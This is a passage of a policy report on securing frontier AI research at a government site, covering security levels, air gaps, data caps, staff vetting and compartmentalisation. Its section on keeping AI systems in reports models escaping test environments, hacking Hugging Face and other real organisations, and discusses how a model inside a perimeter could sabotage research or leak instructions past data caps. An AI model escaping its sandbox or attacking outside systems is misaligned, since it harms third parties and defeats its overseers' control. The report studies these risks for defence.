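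The experts agreed closely about weak attackers and much less about strong ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So the scale is least certain at SL5, the level a government site would presumably aim for. RAND's scale also covers only theft of weights, not sabotage or models that resist their operators.

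### How secure the companies are

In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, the top security level. The best public estimate of the levels companies had reached comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a director of the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make SL5 achievable. Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much lower. He judged this informally, since the companies did not publish their levels. A former member of Anthropic's security team had guessed SL2 to SL3 in February 2024, so by these two estimates progress over 15 months was modest.

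In September 2026 the security start-up Hacktron disclosed that it had broken into OpenAI and then reported the flaws, according to *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (Anadolu, in The Express Tribune, 2026). Hacktron used Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Hacktron combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system and reached internal systems in under 72 hours. The team also compromised employee accounts and got as far as an internal code repository, according to *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026).

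These accounts contain no evidence that Hacktron reached model weights, which a company can guard much more closely than its code. But many algorithmic secrets are in the code. Hacktron, a small firm using a commercial AI model, needed three days, while a foreign intelligence service could spend years trying. Such access would also be worth far more to a rival state than the $6,500 bounty.

Insiders can also be a threat. Prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI employee put a recording device in an executive conference room, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Clayton, an American official, discussed the case in October 2026 and linked it to competition in AI. The case is weaker evidence than the Hacktron breach because it is only an allegation and EconoTimes is a small business news site.

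Government help has limits. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September three agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of someone else's model (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Guards and firewalls do little to stop distillation, because the copier can be a paying customer. A closed site would prevent distillation by outsiders because it would have no customers.

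### The time and cost of reaching SL5

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. Its planned results include a technical standard and a roadmap, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from IST, the policy institute whose chief executive co-leads the group. A preliminary draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. It aims to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding that they need it. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but this does not commit either company to the plan.

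Thiergart and colleagues intend the protection mainly for a developer close to automating its own research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. On that schedule, the protection would arrive at about the same time as the models that most need it, with no allowance for delay.

Cost figures are scarce, and the draft gives no overall cost. The most concrete figure comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by Jeffrey, a former Anthropic employee, who guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget and up to five years of research. Jeffrey did not consider the estimate well calibrated but, like Belfield, doubted that companies would pay for the strictest security without government involvement. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, lead author of RAND's scale, proposes a national programme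 to reach SL5.

A government could supply more than money. Thiergart and colleagues point out that government contractors can buy encryption devices certified to a higher standard than those on the open market, and can use a programme of trusted chip suppliers closed to other private companies. Thiergart and colleagues also question whether private vetting of staff is enough, and whether a company's certification of its own building gives the same assurance as a government inspection. But a company could get most of these things through a government contract.

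For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would improve AI security most. The top answer was a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage, ahead of any technical measure. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that several of their recommendations, though not deterrence, could bring it business. Deterrence, like the offensive operations that Harris and Harris propose, needs a government but not a government-owned site.

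### Walls, devices and the air gap

The outermost layer is the building. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the American rules for SCIFs and call the protected area a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, preferably without windows, and people enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them. Sensors cover every entrance, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying in the open. These measures stop burglars and impostors, soundproofing stops eavesdroppers, and metal shielding and filtered power stop spies from reading the faint signals that all electronic equipment gives off, a technique known as TEMPEST.

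The drawbacks for researchers are a windowless workplace and a slow walk to their desks. The cost of construction is a bigger drawback, but nobody is sure how much it would be. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the computer racks need, or whether the weights should have their own rack, room or building.

The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing inside a Red Zone. The ban targets planted equipment, such as a USB cable that RAND found on sale for $180, which gives an attacker full control of a computer. It also makes copying a model harder. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Researchers inside the zone cannot use their phones or make video calls to colleagues elsewhere. The ban would cover a recorder like the one alleged in the OpenAI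 case only if the executives met inside the zone.

The air gap is meant to stop remote intruders such as Hacktron. It separates the whole SL5 network, including offices and data centres in different cities, from the internet. These sites may connect to each other only through encrypted links, which use encryption devices from two manufacturers in case one device has a flaw. Attackers can still reach an air-gapped network, but they need much more skill and usually a person or device on the inside.

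This layer seriously burdens everyday research. Engineers cannot download a software library when they need it, because all outside data, from training text to code, stays in a separate staging area while a screening system checks it for content planted to corrupt a model and people review what the system flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect content planted by a sophisticated attacker.

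An air gap also prevents a company from serving customers over the internet. According to Nevo, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Thiergart and colleagues respond that the value of the most advanced models will increasingly come from research inside the company. They may be right, but the company still has to pay for its chips in the meantime. A government enclave could accept an air gap much more easily because it has no customers to lose.

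### Chips, encrypted weights and two-person access

An attacker who cannot enter the building may still be able to tamper with equipment before it arrives. A chip altered at the factory could bypass every other protection, so the draft requires buyers to vet their suppliers, inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and choose chips that detect tampering. The main drawback is delay, because chip makers take years to develop security features and a developer has to request them long before it needs them. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, which means that even a government site would depend on foreign factories for a while.

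Encryption protects the weights from someone who already controls part of the computer system. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting them only inside the AI chip, where even the machine's operating system cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step. In Gekker and colleagues' ranking, it came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Confidential computing products were not ready in early 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of the protection, and commercial products were not designed to resist someone with physical access to the hardware.

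Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in a small inner network, the Weight Enclave, where only tested and digitally signed code may run, so researchers cannot type commands into a live session as many of them normally do. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most staff never need to read the weights of the full model.

Those small groups include many of the people a secure facility might be built to serve. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) all have to take place inside the enclave. A scientist studying whether a model is deceiving its operators would therefore face longer delays than a colleague improving code elsewhere on the network. Safety research is still possible at SL5, but these delays would hinder it, and a site built for that research would need enough staff to test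 and sign experimental code quickly.

Two authorised people must be in a Red Zone at all times, so that nobody is alone with the weights. Anyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort, and sensitive operations on the model need two approvals. These rules stop a lone thief but not two who cooperate, and researchers sometimes have to wait for a colleague to become free. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

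### Limits on outgoing data

The innermost layer is designed for the case where every other layer has failed. A hardware device caps how much data can leave the enclave each second, and no software can raise the cap, whoever controls it. The cap protects the weights because they are so large that copying them out through a slow connection takes a long time. One trillion parameters at one byte each make 8 trillion bits, which would take about 2.2 hours to leave at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

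The theft would take 93 days only if the thief could use the line's full capacity. If ordinary work takes up nine tenths of it, the theft takes more than two and a half years, by which time the model is probably obsolete. The protection also depends on the model's size, since a model with a tenth of the parameters could be stolen ten times as fast. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure for the cap.

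RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical, and arithmetic gives some support to both sides. Models write in tokens, word fragments of about four characters, or 32 bits. A line of 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 AI agents that each write 100 tokens a second. That is ample for a team studying one model but would severely constrain a company that runs many thousands of agents. The draft does suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

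The cap also makes it harder to spread a large training run over several data centres, as developers would like to do, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, anything above the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make distributed training impossible, and speculate about a run whose sites exchange disks once a day.

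The cap does little to protect algorithmic secrets because they can be very small files. A 10-kilobyte note on a training method is 80,000 bits, so it could be sent out in 0.08 seconds at 1 megabit per second. Any cap low enough to prevent this would be too low for people to do their work.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published two years after RAND's work on model weights, is RAND's study of this problem. It identifies 44 ways methods can leak and finds that the human ones are highly feasible for every class of attacker. For example, an employee might say too much at a conference or leave a screen visible. The losses can be large, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who stole a year's worth of unpublished methods might therefore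 get about three times as much out of the same chips.

This kind of theft happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI's staff and took details of the design of the company's technology from their conversations, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker is not believed to have obtained any training data or algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the main defence is to divide knowledge among staff, so that fewer people know enough to give a method away.

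### Keeping AI systems in

All these layers defend against outsiders who want the weights. A site for dangerous research would also need to stop its models from reaching the outside world, and in 2026 several companies discovered that they had failed to do this.

On 21 or 22 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). OpenAI's researchers explained at a security conference that on 26 May an internal research model had exploited a flaw in a file repository connected to the test environment, and that agents working together later used the repository to get further (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). The agents eventually ran their own code on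 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and it paused some of its work on models while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The disclosure prompted other developers to check their tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* reports that Anthropic found three Claude models had hacked real organisations during evaluations run by outside groups. Meta disclosed a similar case. Anthropic's assessment in September described a simpler failure than OpenAI's. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, because they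 discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

A real air gap would very probably have prevented these incidents, because a model cannot attack an outside company without a network connection, but any owner, public or private, can install one. A government site might add procedural checks. At an accredited facility, connecting a test machine to the internet would normally require somebody's approval and fail an inspection, so a careless configuration would be less likely to go uncorrected for weeks. However, the British AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with a Claude model, which suggests that such incidents can happen to official testers too. A government site that used outside groups for its tests, as Anthropic did, would also have to impose its rules on them.

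An air gap also does not stop everything a model might do. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI-written experiments to run inside the SL5 network, in confined environments, without full human review of the code. Guards and mantraps do not protect against a model that is already inside. It could sabotage research, mislead the staff or interfere with the machines around it without moving a terabyte of data. The cap on outgoing data is as effective against a model copying its own weights to the outside as it is against a thief, but it does almost nothing to stop a model from sending out instructions, which are as small as the 10-kilobyte note.

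Containment needs monitoring inside the perimeter as well as barriers around it. Thiergart and colleagues say that measures against spies and against misaligned models overlap considerably, but they leave AI-specific measures to later versions of the standard. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosts fifth for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. They probably answered before OpenAI's disclosure, and might rank it higher now. Thiergart is more doubtful about containment than most, and believes that no facility could contain a superintelligence indefinitely. On that view, strong containment is still worth having because it gives people time to find something better.

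### Whether a government site could hold frontier-scale computing

The largest AI data centres now need close to one gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Government laboratories have not run anything comparable. The three largest supercomputers at the Energy Department's laboratories in 2025 each drew about 25 to 40 megawatts, according to the Top500 list, so one of the largest data centres needs at least 25 times as much power. The Genesis Mission's new machines may narrow the gap but not close it.

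The draft standard makes the problem harder because it requires each Weight Enclave to sit in a single facility and large transfers between enclaves to go by disk. A government therefore could not easily assemble a gigawatt from ten smaller laboratories. The site would also need secure power and cooling. Every pipe and cable that crosses the wall of a Red Zone is a possible weak point, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to isolate power and cooling equipment that several zones share. Shielding and filtering power is routine for a small SCIF but would be new at a gigawatt. A single large power supply is also an obvious target for sabotage.

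Cheap land and electricity tend to be far from the cities where AI researchers live, and Thiergart warned that hardly any of them would move to the desert. Under the draft, they could instead work from a guarded office in San Francisco, connected to the distant data centre by encrypted links.

A government that wanted to train frontier models under these conditions would probably have to take over a commercial data centre or pay a company to build one to its specifications. Taking over an existing centre would be faster, but the walls, chips and power systems are the hardest parts to change afterwards. Building a new one would take years, and the government would compete with AI companies for grid connections as well as chips.

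An enclave for studying finished models is a far smaller undertaking. The trillion-parameter model in the example fits in the memory of a single rack of current AI chips, which draws about 100 kilowatts, or a ten-thousandth of a gigawatt. Fine-tuning the model or running many copies would take much more power, but existing national laboratories could supply enough for much interpretability work and dangerous-capability testing. Large-scale automated research needs thousands of copies and constant new training runs, so the government would need something close to the companies' own data centres to do it.

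## Vetting staff and dividing knowledge among them

Walls and air gaps cannot stop leaks through employees. To prevent these leaks, governments have long investigated people before letting them in and told each person only as much as the job requires. Both practices slow research down, and limiting what each person knows can also make the research more dangerous.

### How a person gains access

Nobody can apply for an American security clearance alone, as USFCR notes in *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, its guide for government contractors. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application for a particular job.

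The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. According to AI Frontiers, investigators then check criminal and financial records and may interview friends and family, and some applicants take a polygraph test. An official called an adjudicator weighs the findings and decides whether to grant the clearance. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency says it makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions (DCSA, 2025).

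Cleared people must sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see any secrets. Those who receive the intelligence secrets kept in SCIFs also agree to let the government review what they write on related subjects, including papers, talks and fiction, before they make it public. Both obligations last for life.

That promise would be harder on AI researchers than on most officials, because researchers' careers depend on publishing. Someone who moved to a university after two years at a secure site would need permission to publish any paper that touched on what they had learned at the site. Even if outsiders later discovered one of the site's methods independently, the former employee could not confirm that it worked.

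Vetting continues after someone receives a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA stopped accepting nearly all requests for these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of officials who oversee vetting. Automated systems now search records continuously and send an alert when they find something, such as an arrest. The backlog of cases waiting for an investigator to follow up an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme, and contractors complain that they have no reliable date for an answer.

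Harris and Harris think a superintelligence project needs much more than ordinary vetting. They would check where applicants have travelled and where their relatives live, monitor employees' communications, and require staff to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. They report that the ordinary process misses information that is easy to find. A background-check specialist told them that a criminal record in one county may stay unknown if the person moves across the country. They suggest having private firms run better checks and the government certify the results, probably under an executive order.

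### Eight months for a Top Secret clearance

The closest match for the staff of a contractor-run laboratory is the Pentagon's contractor workforce. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports these averages, in days, for people who apply for the first time:

| Clearance | Opening the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
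| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

Government-wide figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council reports a vetting time of about 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret access, against a target of 75. That figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. It also covers a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), so it is a poor guide for a researcher from industry.

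It is hard to tell whether the wait for contractors is growing. In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) put a Top Secret clearance at 227 days, but DCSA was then counting only the fastest 90% of cases and now counts all of them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that average Top Secret times lengthened between 2022 and 2025. Investigations have sped up a good deal since then, and for contractors the decision now takes longer than the investigation. That delay may be fairly easy to reduce for a project with about a thousand staff, since the government could assign adjudicators to it and move its cases to the front of the queue.

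About 80% of the people the government vets start work before the final decision, on a preliminary one based on fingerprints and a few quick checks. The figure is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data. An ordinary agency can give newcomers unclassified work in the meantime, but an enclave that holds only dangerous experiments would have little such work.

Eight months is about as long as better methods have recently taken to halve the computing a model needs, so a recruit's technical knowledge could be well out of date by the first day of work. Some recruits would also give up. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have passed up government jobs to avoid the vetting, and AI researchers have better alternatives than most. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered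 to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Harris and Harris are more hopeful, though nobody has tested either view. They suspect that many of the best candidates would accept close surveillance and a remote site because they regard superintelligence as a calling and would hate to be left behind.

### Foreign researchers

Most leading AI researchers in the United States appear to come from abroad. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) samples 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a top AI conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. The Chinese share had reached 38% by 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

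A first degree suggests where somebody grew up, but many of these people have since become citizens. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities. The evidence for the frontier developers themselves is only anecdotal. A senior researcher at one of them told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high portion of staff were Chinese nationals. Foreign nationals may therefore make up close to half of the people a secure site would want, but this estimate is very uncertain.

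A site that admitted only citizens would lose the work of researchers who aren't citizens, and might lose some of its leaders too. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports that immigrants founded or co-founded most of the important American AI companies. Jeremy Neufeld, one of the analysts behind that finding, argues that China has far more people and science graduates, so the United States can compete only by drawing on the rest of the world.

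Excluding Chinese researchers could also help China directly. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had come from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of those ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. A rule that shut Chinese researchers out of the most important work would give more of them a reason to leave, and those who left would take what they had learned at American companies. Suspicion alone may also drive researchers away. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

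The security concern is still real. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes Silicon Valley's fear of theft by Chinese nationals as "not unfounded". Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese agencies pressure researchers through relatives in China, escalating from limits on the relatives' health care or careers to prison. They also said that the agencies target American citizens of Chinese origin. If so, a citizenship rule would miss many of the people at risk. At Los Alamos, such a rule would have excluded only one of the two scientists known to have spied for the Soviet Union, because one came with the British mission and the other was a young American from Harvard.

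Harris and Harris would rather expand the Limited Access Authorization, a permit that lets a foreign national see particular classified information without a full clearance. Under current rules the permit covers information only up to the Secret level and excludes intelligence secrets, so a Top Secret site would need a new rule as well as more permits.

The Manhattan Project's leaders judged people case by case, weighing the risk each person posed against what they could contribute, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes, and in June 1943 an army investigator reported that he might still have ties to the party. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, nevertheless ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month, calling him "absolutely essential". Groves later wrote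 that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. A site that let such an agency decide would therefore probably reject some of the people it needed most.

### How compartmentalisation works

Vetting will sometimes fail, and compartmentalisation limits what a wrongly cleared person can give away. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that halves its computing costs. A security officer has to decide exactly what is secret, which might be how the method works, how much it saves, or that it exists. The officer and the research manager then work out what each of the laboratory's tasks requires staff to know. The engineers who run the data centre may need to know only that training runs will be shorter, while the programmers who build the method into the training software need its full details.

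The manager puts those programmers' names on an access list and briefs them, and they keep their code and notes in a store that nobody else can open. Colleagues in other groups receive a finished tool that applies the method without revealing how it works. A few directors belong to several compartments so that they can fit the pieces together. When a programmer changes jobs, the officer can take the name off the list, but the programmer will still remember the method.

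An example with invented numbers shows why dividing knowledge is useful. Suppose that 1,000 people work at a site, that each has a 0.2% chance of leaking in any year, and that they leak independently of one another. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is 0.998^1,000, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. If every employee knows all of the site's secrets, a single leak may expose them all.

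If the site divides its staff into 20 groups of 50 who share nothing outside their group, the chance of some leak at the site is still 86%, because the same people work there. But the chance that any given group's secrets escape each year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. A rival who needs one particular method has only that chance of getting it, and one who needs all 20 groups' secrets at once has practically none. Over five years, though, the chance that a given group leaks rises to about 39%.

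Dividing knowledge among staff limits who can discuss their work with whom. A thousand people form 499,500 possible pairs of colleagues, but if they are split into 20 groups of 50, only 24,500 of those pairs are within the same group. About 95% of the pairs can therefore no longer talk freely about their work. Most of them would never have had anything useful to say to each other, but nobody can know beforehand which ones would have.

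The result overstates security in one respect, because real leaks are not independent. A foreign service would target the people who know most rather than choose at random. If ten directors can see into every group, the chance that one of them leaks everything is about 2% a year on the same assumptions, and probably higher once a spy agency has identified them.

### Which AI work can be divided

Some parts of AI development separate much more cleanly than others. A rough ranking, from easiest to hardest, might be:

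| Work | What the staff need to know | How well it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and networks | The size of each job and the traffic between machines | Well |
| Collecting and cleaning data | What data the trainers want, and how well it worked | Fairly well |
| Testing finished models | How to question the model and what to look for | Well for abilities, badly for hidden behaviour |
| Training methods | The data, the limits of the hardware, earlier experiments | Badly |
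| Safety research | The weights, the training history, records of failures | Worst of all |

Hardware engineers can keep a data centre running without knowing what the model learns. Data teams can deliver text to a specification, but the recipe for mixing different kinds of data is itself a valuable secret. When a model turns out badly, the data team also needs to know what is wrong with it to find the cause. Training methods are hard to split because they interact. A change that helps with one kind of data or size of model may do harm with another, so people working on separate methods have to compare results.

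Separation helps with some testing. If the people who write the test questions keep them from the people who prepare training data, the model cannot learn the answers in advance. An outside tester who only sends questions to a model can also measure what it can do, but this access may not be enough to tell whether the model is hiding something.

Suppose a model deceives its testers. A safety researcher would want to examine the model's weights to see what was happening inside it, then compare saved copies from different stages of training to find out when the deception began. The researcher would then look at the data and rewards used at that stage, and ask whether other teams had seen the same thing and dismissed it as a glitch. This would require information from at least four compartments. If each request took a week to approve, an inquiry that might have taken two days would take a month.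 The researcher would also have to know enough to make the right requests.

It is especially hard to decide who should see records of failures. An account of how a model got round its safeguards is close to a set of instructions for doing it again, so a security officer has good reason to restrict it, but it is also the document that other safety researchers most need to read. OpenAI was slow to act on early signals before the Hugging Face breach even without government compartments, and strict ones would have made such signals harder to connect.

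A site could let its safety staff see everything and accept the risk. In the example, giving another 50 safety researchers access to all 20 groups would bring back a 9.5% yearly chance that one person could expose the whole project, and would raise the risk to any one group's secrets from 9.5% to about 18%. That is a considerable increase, but 18% is still far below 86%. The site could also make the team smaller, and vet and monitor its members more closely than anyone else.

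### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

The Manhattan Project tried strict division of knowledge at some sites and open discussion at others, at the same time. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. He did not think scientists deserved special treatment. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw their work as only one of many critical components.

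Oppenheimer, whom Groves had put in charge of the laboratory at Los Alamos, won an exception. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules he had settled by June 1943. Anyone could read a document if it would help them work better or more securely. Group leaders could release particular pieces of information, and the library kept a list of who had access to what. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation but urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems.

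Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, even though Los Alamos needed that information.

In exchange for this freedom, the scientists lived in isolation. Two fences surrounded the technical area, censors read the mail, and for a long time residents could leave the neighbourhood only in an emergency. Oppenheimer had accepted from the start that free talk inside the laboratory required tight control of what information left it. The scientists were still careless with documents, and night patrols confiscated about thirty unlocked ones a week.

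The physicist Richard Feynman, who joined the project as a graduate student, saw that sharing information could speed up the work. Before he moved to Los Alamos, his superior sent him to the research groups in Chicago to learn about their problems. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls suggesting a different approach to one group, which then solved in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months. At Los Alamos he later supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they invented better procedures and finished nine problems in three months.

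He describes a danger at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated uranium for the bomb. The senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know what they were making. They kept getting a measurement wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against army policy. He saw men wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified kind in the same way. They said they would, and had not considered that it might explode until he asked.

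The army had considered safety. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much at once. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium atoms. According to Feynman, a hundredth of that amount in water could start a reaction that would kill the people nearby with radiation. The need-to-know rule had kept anyone from combining the physicists' knowledge of this effect with the plant managers' knowledge of where the containers were.

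Feynman went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Boxes of uranium stood in large lots on one side of a wall, and Segrè had not noticed that there were more on the other side. To fix the problem, the plant only had to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and space the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless the physics was explained to the staff. The army gave way, according to *Process Wednesday* (Chemjobber, 2013), a chemist's blog post about the episode.

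Feynman told these stories decades later to entertain, so the numbers and dialogue may be embellished. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. His point about understanding is believable in any case, because no list of rules can cover every arrangement of boxes in a large plant, and a worker who knows why the boxes must stand apart can recognise a dangerous arrangement that the list leaves out.

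The Manhattan Project delivered its bomb in under three years, so Groves's rule clearly did not prevent it from succeeding. The rule worked best in production, where thousands of people repeated steps that somebody else had designed, and badly where people had to discover something or notice an unexpected hazard. Much of frontier AI development is discovery, and its hazards are less well understood than those of uranium were in 1944. An AI site run like Oak Ridge would probably create hazards like the boxes on either side of the wall. For example, one team might know that a model was good at hacking while another knew that the test machine had a working internet connection.

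### What AI companies already do

AI companies guard model weights, which few of their staff need to read, more closely than ideas. Ideas are harder to restrict in companies with a history of open conversation. OpenAI has tried restricting them by project, a mild form of need-to-know. While it was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space.

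Insiders describe much looser habits elsewhere. In 2020, when they were independent researchers with friends in the field, Harris and Harris began hearing about confidential training runs, and they say leaks remain extremely common. A former OpenAI researcher told them about a flaw that went unaddressed for months and that, in the researcher's judgement, would have let any employee copy model weights out of the company undetected. Most of their sources are anonymous and many are critics of their former employers, so these accounts may not be typical.

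Current and former researchers also told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times as efficient and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. If so, any member of a 50-person compartment could leak it in one short conversation. A company can also do little to stop researchers from sharing what they know after they leave. California does not enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor, so a departing researcher can join a rival the next week. Trade secret law forbids the researcher to pass on the method, but breaches are hard to prove. A government site has an advantage because the government can threaten employees with prison for disclosing classified information, at least if they stay within reach of American courts.

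### Yudkowsky on closure

People have argued for secrecy in AI research on grounds of safety, rather than national advantage, since at least 2017. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted six requirements for a project that could build AGI safely. He later published the draft nearly unedited as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Two of the requirements concern secrecy. The others are trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, a serious approach to alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), and enough resources.

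Yudkowsky requires a project to have what he calls research closure, the ability to keep code, designs and ideas from outsiders. Closure protects the lead that gives a careful project time for safety work. The project will lose that lead if it publishes its discoveries or lets them leak. Operational security, or "opsec", keeps thieves from breaching closure. The level Yudkowsky considers adequate resembles security at a nuclear laboratory. It includes screening like that for a government clearance, an air-gapped server room with guards, and enough protection that a major government could not quietly steal the work without a special effort.

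He describes a higher level, with military-grade security, but doubts that anyone should aim for it. An organisation able to provide that security would be hard to trust with the result, and the attempt might change how the researchers think. So although he is one of the strongest advocates of secrecy in AI research, he does not clearly support putting that research under a defence or intelligence agency.

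MIRI's own summary of its strategy, also from 2017, limits how far a project can divide its knowledge by requiring that developers be able to explain what each part of their system is doing and why the parts are safe in combination. People who know only one compartment's work can't give that explanation. On this view, a project should keep information from outsiders but share it among its members, which is much closer to how Oppenheimer's laboratory worked than to how Groves's plants did. This means trusting a fairly large group of people with nearly everything. MIRI said at the time that no existing project met all its conditions.

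## The legal power to make AI research secret

People who take a job at a secure site promise to keep its secrets. A government that wanted to keep dangerous AI research secret would also have to restrict people who made no such promise, such as a university group that finds a much cheaper way to train models, or a start-up that plans to publish its model weights. The American government has strong powers over information it owns or pays for, but much weaker powers over other information.

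### Classification and private research

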